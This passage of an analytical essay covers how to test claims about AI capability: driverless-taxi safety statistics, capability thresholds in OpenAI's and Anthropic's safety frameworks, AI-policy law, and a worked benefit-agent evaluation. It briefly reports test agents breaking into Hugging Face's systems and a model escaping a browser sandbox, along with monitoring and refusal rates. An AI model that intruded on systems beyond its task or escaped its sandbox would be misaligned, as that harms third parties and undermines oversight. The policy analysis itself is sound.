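His record still compares well with that of the people he was arguing against. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his count none has come true.

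### What Brooks asked of driverless taxis

Brooks's taxi predictions show how hard it can be to tell when people have started using a technology that a sceptic doubted. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this".

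He did not mark the prediction wrong. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff, and in his experience they are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for such cases, where a result looks like the predicted achievement but depends on people behind the scenes.

This is partly fair, because in 2018 companies were promising cars that needed no human help, and the industry defines the relevant level of automation the same way. But Brooks's written prediction did not mention remote staff, and he added the new category only after the service existed. Zhu and Cai warn against treating every human intervention as proof that a system is not acting for itself. Brooks could answer them by naming a rate of intervention he would accept. He has written that this rate will decide whether the business is profitable, but he gives no figure,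 and the companies do not publish their rates.

In his mid-2026 update, Brooks relaxed the rule for judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote operators, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He still expects to be right, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025, planned to serve ten by the end of 2026, and would have to reach 50 the following year.

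Brooks deserves credit for making his prediction easier to refute before the deadline, but he has not applied the relaxed rule to his 2032 prediction, where it would make more difference. If remote help is allowed, only the inflexible stopping places keep that prediction from being refuted. He has some evidence for this objection. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) describes a Waymo that left him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes talking to customer support.

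### Crash rates per million miles

Other sceptics asked whether the cars were safe, which is easier to measure. Waymo's cars had travelled 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. These are Waymo's own figures, cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring such cars as they move into new conditions.

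Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano have published peer-reviewed comparisons of the company's cars with human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo's cars were in about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. For crashes reported to the police, the rates were 2.1 for Waymo's cars and 4.68 for human drivers.

The injury rate is based on only about four crashes (0.6 × 7.1). But human drivers would have had about twenty over the same distance, and a difference that large would almost never occur by chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the team's 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

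The human crash rate takes more work to calculate than Waymo's. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year in the United States by 3.2 trillion miles of driving and gets 2.1 crashes per million miles. This is the same as Waymo's rate in the first study, so a careless reader could conclude that the cars were no safer than human drivers.

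The two figures measure different things. Kusano's team counted vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human total but one to the national count of crashes. The national mileage also includes motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, while Waymo had driven mostly on city streets. The researchers therefore adjusted the human figures for the type of vehicle and road. They also corrected for unreported crashes. This correction raises the human rate and depends on an estimate, so a sceptic has reason to ask how much of the difference would remain without it.

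Insurance claims are a check that depends less on who reports a crash. The table combines the first crash study with a comparison of claims over 25.3 million miles in four cities.

| Human drivers used for comparison | Outcome | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on similar roads | Crash with a reported injury | 80% |
| Drivers on similar roads | Crash reported to the police | 55% |
| All insured drivers | Claim for damage to property | 88% |
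| All insured drivers | Claim for injury | 92% |
| Drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids | Claim for damage to property | 86% |
| Drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids | Claim for injury | 90% |

Waymo also does well in the comparison with recent cars, so its good results are not due only to many people driving old ones. The insurance figures may be better than the crash figures partly because liability claims depend on who was at fault, and other drivers may cause many of the crashes that involve a Waymo.

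Waymo employees helped write both kinds of study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* tests their results using crashes from all the companies that must report them to the federal government. It compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage figures. If intersection crashes have fallen more than other kinds, they should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes, and the results are in the same direction as Kusano's. But this method cannot show that the total has fallen, because the shares would stay the same if every type of crash became rarer, or more common, by the same proportion.

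### What the crash rates leave out

A record of safe driving applies to the places where the cars drove. By the end of 2025, Waymo had passenger services in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Brooks points out that significant snow is rare in those cities and in the five that Waymo planned to add in 2026. He also reports that Waymo pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. The crash rates are good evidence for someone choosing a taxi in Phoenix but much weaker evidence for someone deciding whether to allow the cars in Minneapolis.

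Crash rates are also a poor measure of how much the cars rely on people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Such stoppages don't add to the crash rate, even if they hold up an ambulance.

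Brooks writes that Waymo cars are believed to need remote advice every few miles, though he gives no source. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to do small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. This help is no objection to the claim that Waymo's service carries passengers more safely than human drivers do, because the staff are part of the service. But nobody outside the company can judge the claim that a computer can do a taxi driver's job alone without knowing how often the cars ask for help.

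Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare for the record to show whether the cars have a lower death rate. Americans had about 1.34 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, 170.7 million miles would produce about 2.3 deaths on average, and none about 10% of the time (e^−2.3 ≈ 0.10). A company would need about 224 million miles without a death, or about 354 million with one, to show at the usual 95% standard that its cars have a lower rate.

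Smaller differences take much longer to detect. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a company would need about five billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing it. No fleet of the present size could soon give sceptics proof about deaths unless its cars were far safer than human drivers. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis, because it includes fast rural roads. Serious injuries are a more practical test, since they are more common than deaths and much closer to what people fear than minor damage is.

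### When use misleads

Cruise, owned by General Motors, shows that a service can spread before it is ready. It was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, and then expanded to others. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian for tens of feet after another vehicle had hit her. Cruise had not been fully open about its safety problems, according to Brooks, and it later admitted that people had been intervening a few per cent of the time. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. A test based on the number of cities served would have shown Cruise well on the way to passing just before the service failed.

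Language models spread even more easily, because a new user needs only an account. Lawyers and judges have used them to write documents that cite invented cases. As Zhu and Cai point out, a product's availability is evidence that a company deployed it, not that it is reliable. Heavy use is stronger evidence of reliability if users can see the errors and stop paying. The lawyers could have checked their citations, but some found out that the cases were invented only when a court did.

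Records of use can also exaggerate what AI adds if they measure the wrong thing. Suppose a company's programmers write three times as much code after it adopts AI, but it releases only a quarter more software and downloads do not rise.

A believer who measured output by the amount of code could say that AI had tripled it, but the gain would be modest if measured by releases and zero if measured by downloads. Releases are closer than code to what customers want, but they could lag behind code because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, or because AI makes it easy to write more code than a product needs. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote more code with AI but took longer to finish their tasks.

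Downloads measure demand as well as quality. If every developer releases a quarter more software, users do not gain a quarter more time to try it, so downloads could stay flat even if the new programs were excellent. A company that wants to know whether AI has made its programmers more productive should therefore measure something that the programmers control and customers value, such as the number of requested features that work a month after release.

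### The cost of waiting

If people don't keep using a system, that is only weak evidence that it isn't capable, just as with failure on the very hard tests described earlier. A capable system may go unused because it is expensive, the law forbids it, or people prefer their old habits.

The wait for everyday use can last decades. Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987. He rode in one of Google's in 2012, and by August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Much of that time went into improving the cars, so the sceptics were right to doubt the early ones. But a criterion based on fifty cities would not distinguish the 1987 car from the 2026 taxi, because both would fail it.

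Brooks estimates that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping an economy takes more than 50. When a reader suggested that AI might be quicker, he replied that people always believe their own time is different. His examples, such as Linux, support the general pattern, but an employer deciding whether to retrain staff can't tell from them how long a particular AI system will take, and can't wait 20 years to find out.

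National statistics have the same weakness, as does the bet on economic growth. In a 2026 post on *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment below 5%, which he took to fit their account of AI and jobs. The figures do fit that account, but someone who thought that AI could already do many office jobs and that firms had not yet reorganised around it would have expected much the same. The statistics therefore hardly distinguish between the two views of what AI can do.

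Waiting for records of everyday use is most dangerous when an AI ability could cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers do not have to go through slow organisational adoption. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system that a criminal can start using the day it appears. Their argument that jobs will change slowly is therefore no reason for a public body to wait for records of use before testing whether AI can help someone attack a power grid.

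For long tasks, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues favour "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give a system one large real task and report in detail what happened. Such a test doesn't require people to be using the system already, but it needs good records. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not stated how many attempts came first or exactly what counted as human help. It also did not release the code, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied one of the many simple operating systems that students publish online. The researchers still thought the run added to the evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck, and they praised Google for giving the cost.

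## Capability thresholds in company and government policy

A company or public body that fears what an AI system could do can't wait for years of use to find out, so some have decided in advance which findings would make them act. An if-then commitment is a pre-committed criterion of this kind. If a model has a specified capability, its developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay the model until they are.

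In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who has since joined Anthropic, argued that people can adopt if-then commitments without agreeing on whether the dangers are close. They need only agree that certain abilities would call for certain protections. A sceptic who thinks AI will never help anyone make a biological weapon can readily sign one, because he expects never to have to act on it.

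Some companies had already made such promises. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called "a living document". When Karnofsky wrote, sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by early 2025. By December 2024, Karnofsky (2024) reported significant interest from governments as well. But in these frameworks the company writes the test, marks it and can rewrite it. Outsiders therefore need a way to tell whether a threshold has been met and whether the company then did what it had promised.

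### OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

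- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI's policy requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI fixes pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but the advisory group then makes a "holistic" judgement using all the evidence.

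OpenAI described how it applied this threshold to GPT-6 Astra in three 2026 announcements: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August), and *Path to Astra* (1 September).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
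| 18 August | Early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | The new safety requirements for that run were in place | Restarted the run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Prepared to release it, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a group of testers |

The evidence for the September decision was substantial. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended web browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating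 system from an ordinary user's account.

This shows that Astra can find and exploit new flaws, and outsiders can check the two previously unknown ones once the software's maintainers have confirmed them. But the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, while the announcement describes work on a browser and an operating system and does not specify how much the experts helped. Because the threshold gives no number for "many", an outsider could not have shown whether Astra had met it. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a company in a greater hurry could have used the same wording to justify the less cautious decision.

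### Whether OpenAI halted development

In mid-August, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra because that work met the stricter security rules, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI can argue that this partial pause fits the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified good enough safeguards. But the 2025 framework contained no Critical standard to compare the new rules against.

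The framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August OpenAI still described an update as future work, and two weeks later it applied the 2025 thresholds to Astra. Within 25 days of first suspecting the problem, OpenAI had therefore worked out what a Critical model needed and judged that Astra, a model it wanted to release, had sufficient safeguards.

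OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this phrase is almost meaningless because it could fit any level of danger. OpenAI did report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a clear improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, leaving other safeguards to catch it. OpenAI had not said beforehand what refusal rate would be good enough.

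It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold. OpenAI cited both the early results from Astra and an incident in July, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring rules are better evidence that the threshold had an effect. After 7 August, OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, not just training and tests. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

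OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In both cases it cited doubts about its safeguards, not a new capability level. A framework based only on capabilities would not have covered these reasons to stop. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

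### When failing to rule out an ability is enough

OpenAI acted on 7 August before it believed that Astra was Critical. Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people make certain weapons. OpenAI went further in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, saying it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

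These decisions reverse the burden of proof in most of the disputes described so far, where the believer has to show that AI can do something. Here the developer has to show that a model lacks a capability, because wrongly assuming that it is harmless could do far more damage than an unnecessary delay.

Suppose that delaying a model to add protections costs $200 million, and that releasing it unprotected would cause $20 billion of damage on average if it has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that the delay would prevent all of that damage. Delaying is then cheaper whenever:

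probability of the ability > cost of delay ÷ cost of a miss

With these figures, that means any probability above 1%. Suppose testers start at a probability of 10% and run a test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. The table shows what they should conclude if the model gives no sign of the ability.

| Evidence | Chance that the model has the ability | Expected damage if released | Cheaper choice |
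|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | $2 billion | Delay |
| No sign on a test that misses 20% of dangerous models | 2.3% | $457 million | Delay |
| No sign on a test that misses 5% of dangerous models | 0.6% | $116 million | Release |

In the middle row, the testers should delay the model even though they are almost 98% sure it is harmless. A sceptic can accept that decision without changing her mind about what AI can do. For the same reason, a believer can't treat "we cannot rule it out" as evidence that a model has an ability. In this calculation, "ruling out" means bringing the probability below 1%, which the developer can do by paying for a better test.

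The weakness of this reasoning is that it depends heavily on the estimated cost of a miss. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a miss would cost $200 billion, testers would have to bring the probability below 0.1%, and the better test in the table would not be enough. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can reject every test. OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as the minimum it can do. This is sensible, but it means a poor score alone can never clear a model. A regulator that reverses the burden of proof should therefore state, as a sceptic should, what result would satisfy it.

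In biology, it can be hard to prove either that AI helps beginners or that it doesn't. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI but could not rule one out, so its result would not be enough for whichever side had to prove its case.

### Anthropic's revised promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had promised to pause development if the company could not make a model adequately safe. Semafor and others reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

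The argument for this change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer if a less careful rival carries on. OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause for the same problem. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

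Anthropic changed its policy openly, months before it said it had met the research threshold described below, so the change meets part of the rule for fair revision. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind and pausing is expensive, and Anthropic removed its promise for that case. If every leading company made its promise depend on the others, each could cite its rivals as a reason to continue, and none would have to stop first.

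The policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's tests and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements may be right, but a reader cannot tell how much more help would have put the model over CB-2. Nobody can settle the question by having people try to make the weapons, and publishing detailed results might help an attacker. Outsiders will therefore have to rely on proxy measures, or on evaluators with access to the private evidence.

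Anthropic has been more precise about some of its safety work. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It gave a deadline of 1 January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and promised a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. Anthropic again judged its own results, but the comparison and the deadline leave less room for argument than a phrase such as "significantly uplift".

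### A twofold speed-up in research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model would meet this threshold if its help doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The threshold contains a number, so an outsider with the right data could try to check it.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development over about eleven weeks from August to October 2026, using the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

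The threshold of 2 falls well inside that interval, so the measurement cannot show whether Anthropic had reached it. The answer also depends on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part caused by AI. If AI caused two-thirds of it, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.6 times the old rate (1 + 0.9 × ⅔). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) summarises METR's further reasons for caution. The speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to mark, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper.

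Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Programmers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI saved them time, which is a good reason to distrust that figure. Even if the estimate is right, staff productivity has risen far more than the pace of progress, so something else must limit the pace.

Outsiders cannot easily check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted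 that the redactions make the work harder to check but thought that publishing a roadmap for rivals would be worse. His worry is reasonable. The redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which is still better than relying on the company's alone.

Anthropic's verdict changed quickly. In a filing before its stock market launch, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When METR's assessment appeared on 5 November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Four days later, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a new filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it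 expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

As Zinner points out, the two documents can both be true, because one covers a single model and the other covers the company's overall research. Acting on a forecast also gives a company time to prepare. But nobody outside the company can check what Anthropic expects from models it has not built, and if it had wanted to avoid the threshold, it could have relied on the verdict on Mythos 5.2 alone. Whoever writes a criterion should state whether it applies to one model or to a company's overall progress, and whether a forecast is enough to meet it.

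It is less clear what meeting the threshold changed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would try out a waiting period before advanced models could help develop their successors. These are real sacrifices for a company that has just sold shares to the public, but Amodei presented them as voluntary steps towards new legislation, so they are weak evidence that the policy forced Anthropic to act.

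Anthropic may also change the policy again. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was already considering an update on human control over the development of its models. Now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met, readers will suspect that it changed the policy to avoid the consequence of meeting the threshold if a new version doesn't follow the rule for fair revision.

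### The argument over waiting for evidence

Governments face the same choice with less information. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence and an ability arrives suddenly, it may be too late to protect people.

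In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and co-authors called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wanted more research into risks, more openness from developers, and a blueprint that matches possible future conditions, such as a model gaining a certain ability, to possible responses. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. With such a blueprint, a government could wait for evidence and already have possible responses worked out when it arrives.

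Stephen Casper and co-authors replied to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is indispensable, but warned that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They also pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed starting with rules that help people identify and study the risks.

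The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want developers to disclose more. They disagree mainly about what governments should do in the meantime, which depends on how much warning governments will get. If abilities appear gradually and developers report them, a government can write its blueprint and wait. But METR's experience supports Casper's side on one point, because the best evidence about research speed was inside the company, which decided how much of it the public would see. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure may therefore never receive the evidence it is waiting for.

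A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that companies should pause now because AI systems have met or nearly met triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively. This is a useful check on whether people have slowly become used to things that once would have alarmed them. But the post chooses its triggers after the results are known, and counting those that are only "nearly met" lowers the standard further.

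### Thresholds in law

Current laws mostly do not test abilities directly. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The trigger is clear because a developer can estimate the number of calculations before training begins. But that number is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a poorer one as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

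California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, also uses a computing threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to decide which models it covers. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they set capability thresholds, and forbids materially false statements about whether they follow those frameworks. This makes it riskier for a company to violate its commitments, but a vague commitment still rules out little. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European code of practice.

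Since October, the companies have proposed going further. Anthropic promised to revise an early draft bill after it leaked and safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, and independent tests that would allow a government to block an unsafe model even if its developer wanted to proceed.

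Hours later, OpenAI proposed thresholds shared by the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To measure progress towards each threshold, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the correct next pieces the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then:

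perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity is precise, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator would need at least to test every company's model on the same secret text and have an independent body run the test.

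Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. A ban would still need a threshold, since someone would have to decide which systems are too powerful for people to control.

Amodei's proposed limit on AI that improves AI would be easier to check. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* describes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new leading model may help build a more capable one. An inspector could check this from a company's records without judging how capable the model is, provided the law defines which models count as new and what counts as help.

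## How to write a criterion, with a worked example

Suppose that Eastmere, an English city, receives 6,000 applications a year for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. A supplier offers Eastmere an AI agent that would decide the applications without staff reviewing its decisions. The city's digital director thinks the agent can do this, but the head of the appeals team doubts it. Eastmere, its staff and its figures are invented, but the benefit rules and national statistics below are real.

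The proposal goes further than a current government pilot in Dorset, Camden and elsewhere, in which an AI tool helps to assess planning applications. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), from the ministry responsible for local government, stresses that the planning officer remains the decision maker. Eastmere wants to know whether its staff can stop checking the AI's work. That requires stronger evidence, because a mistake would reach a tenant before any official saw it.

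### Narrow the claim

"The agent can handle housing benefit" is too vague to test. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) shows how one score can seem to support very different claims. A model scored 87% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions. A reader might take this to mean that the model reasons like a graduate student, can write a research paper, or can help with school homework, but each of these claims needs different evidence.

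The two officials settle on the claim that the agent can decide every new application in Eastmere, from receiving the form to sending the letter, making serious errors in fewer than 1% of cases and no more often than caseworkers do. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies of failed government algorithms, such as the one in the Dutch benefits scandal, often find that officials concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it, so the two officials include the whole process in their claim.

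They also have to define a serious error. Existing tolerances vary widely. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) separately reports errors of 10p a week or less. According to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), auditors of American food benefits ignored errors of up to $56 in 2024. Eastmere counts a decision as a serious error if it refuses an eligible applicant, pays an ineligible one, or gets the award wrong by more than £10 a week.

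Neither a caseworker nor an agent can be blamed for missing a job that the applicant concealed, so Eastmere judges each decision on the information that the applicant supplied or that the rules required the decision-maker to request. If an agent never asks for a required bank statement, errors caused by the missing statement still count against it.

### Draw real cases, including hard ones

Eastmere selects applications at random as they arrive. A caseworker decides each one as usual and the agent decides it separately, but only the caseworker's decision takes effect. New applications cannot have been in the model's training data, and the agent can ask for missing evidence, which it could not do with an old file. The office sends applicants questions from both the caseworker and the agent, but shows each of the two only the answers to their own questions.

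The sample has to include people whose applications fail. The American food-benefit audits that Chohlas-Wood describes sample households already receiving benefits, so their error rate leaves out families that officials wrongly refused.

A random sample may contain too few hard cases. Suppose that 5% of applications are hard and the agent gets 10% of those wrong, but only 0.2% of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.69% (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.2%), which meets the 1% standard even though the agent gets one in ten hard applications wrong.

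Housing benefit has many rules with exceptions to exceptions. The value of an applicant's home does not count as savings, but the value of a property they own and do not live in does. If they fled that property for fear of violence and intend to return, its value is ignored, normally for up to 12 months. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that language models sometimes mishandled rules like these. In Canada, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that models could not correctly pick out the relevant notes in child-welfare files, especially in complex cases.

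Eastmere therefore draws an extra random sample from types of application that the head of appeals has listed as hard, and sets a separate pass mark for it. Auditors of English councils already do something similar. DWP's *HBAP Module 6* (2026) tells them to include minimum numbers of certain kinds of claim, such as those from people in temporary or supported accommodation, as well as examples of errors found the year before.

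### Measure the caseworkers' errors

National figures give only a rough idea of how often caseworkers make mistakes. For the year to March 2026, DWP estimated that 18 in 100 housing-benefit claims were wrong, with 15 overpaid and 3 underpaid. Most of the money overpaid was due to fraud or claimants' mistakes. Officials' errors led to overpayments worth 0.5% of spending, but this share of money cannot be compared with a share of decisions. DWP attributes all underpayments in these figures to official error, so officials evidently underpay about 3 claims in 100, some by small amounts.

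Eastmere gets a better baseline by judging its caseworkers' decisions on the same applications that the agent decides. If it finds 15 serious errors in 773 decisions, the caseworkers' rate is about 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 3.2%. A rate of 2% would mean about 120 serious errors a year.

### Fix the system, its cost and the preparation

Small differences in instructions can change the result. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gave five leading models a child-welfare prediction task 30 times each. Without a hint, the models aimed at the right target in 0 to 24 of 30 runs, depending on the model. With a description of the context, every model did so in all 30. Without a hint, GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the issue in 28 runs but did not aim at the right target in any of them. Eastmere's judges should therefore mark what the agent decides, not how well it explains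 itself.

Better instructions can also cause new errors. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a rival system based on explicit rules, so they have an interest in finding faults in language models. But they published their test cases. In one of their tests, with 68 cases under invented spacecraft rules, a prompt designed to stop wrongful refusals cut them from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals. Anyone tuning an agent should count both kinds of error.

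Eastmere gives the supplier eight weeks and 200 practice applications to prepare. The supplier then freezes the model version, instructions and tools. The agent gets one attempt at each application. Staff forward its questions, but it gets no other help. The total cost, including staff time, must not exceed £12 per application.

### Name the judges and the deadline

Three experienced assessors from other councils will act as judges. Two separately work out the correct award for each application before seeing what anyone decided, and the third settles any difference. The office then compares their answer with both decisions. If the judges need to see a decision, they see it in a standard template that doesn't show who made it.

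The judges need to be thorough. American auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information, whereas a quick income check in one state that Chohlas-Wood cites took under five minutes. The judges also need to be accurate, because if they wrongly found a serious error in 0.5% of correct decisions, a perfect agent would appear to make about four errors in 773 decisions.

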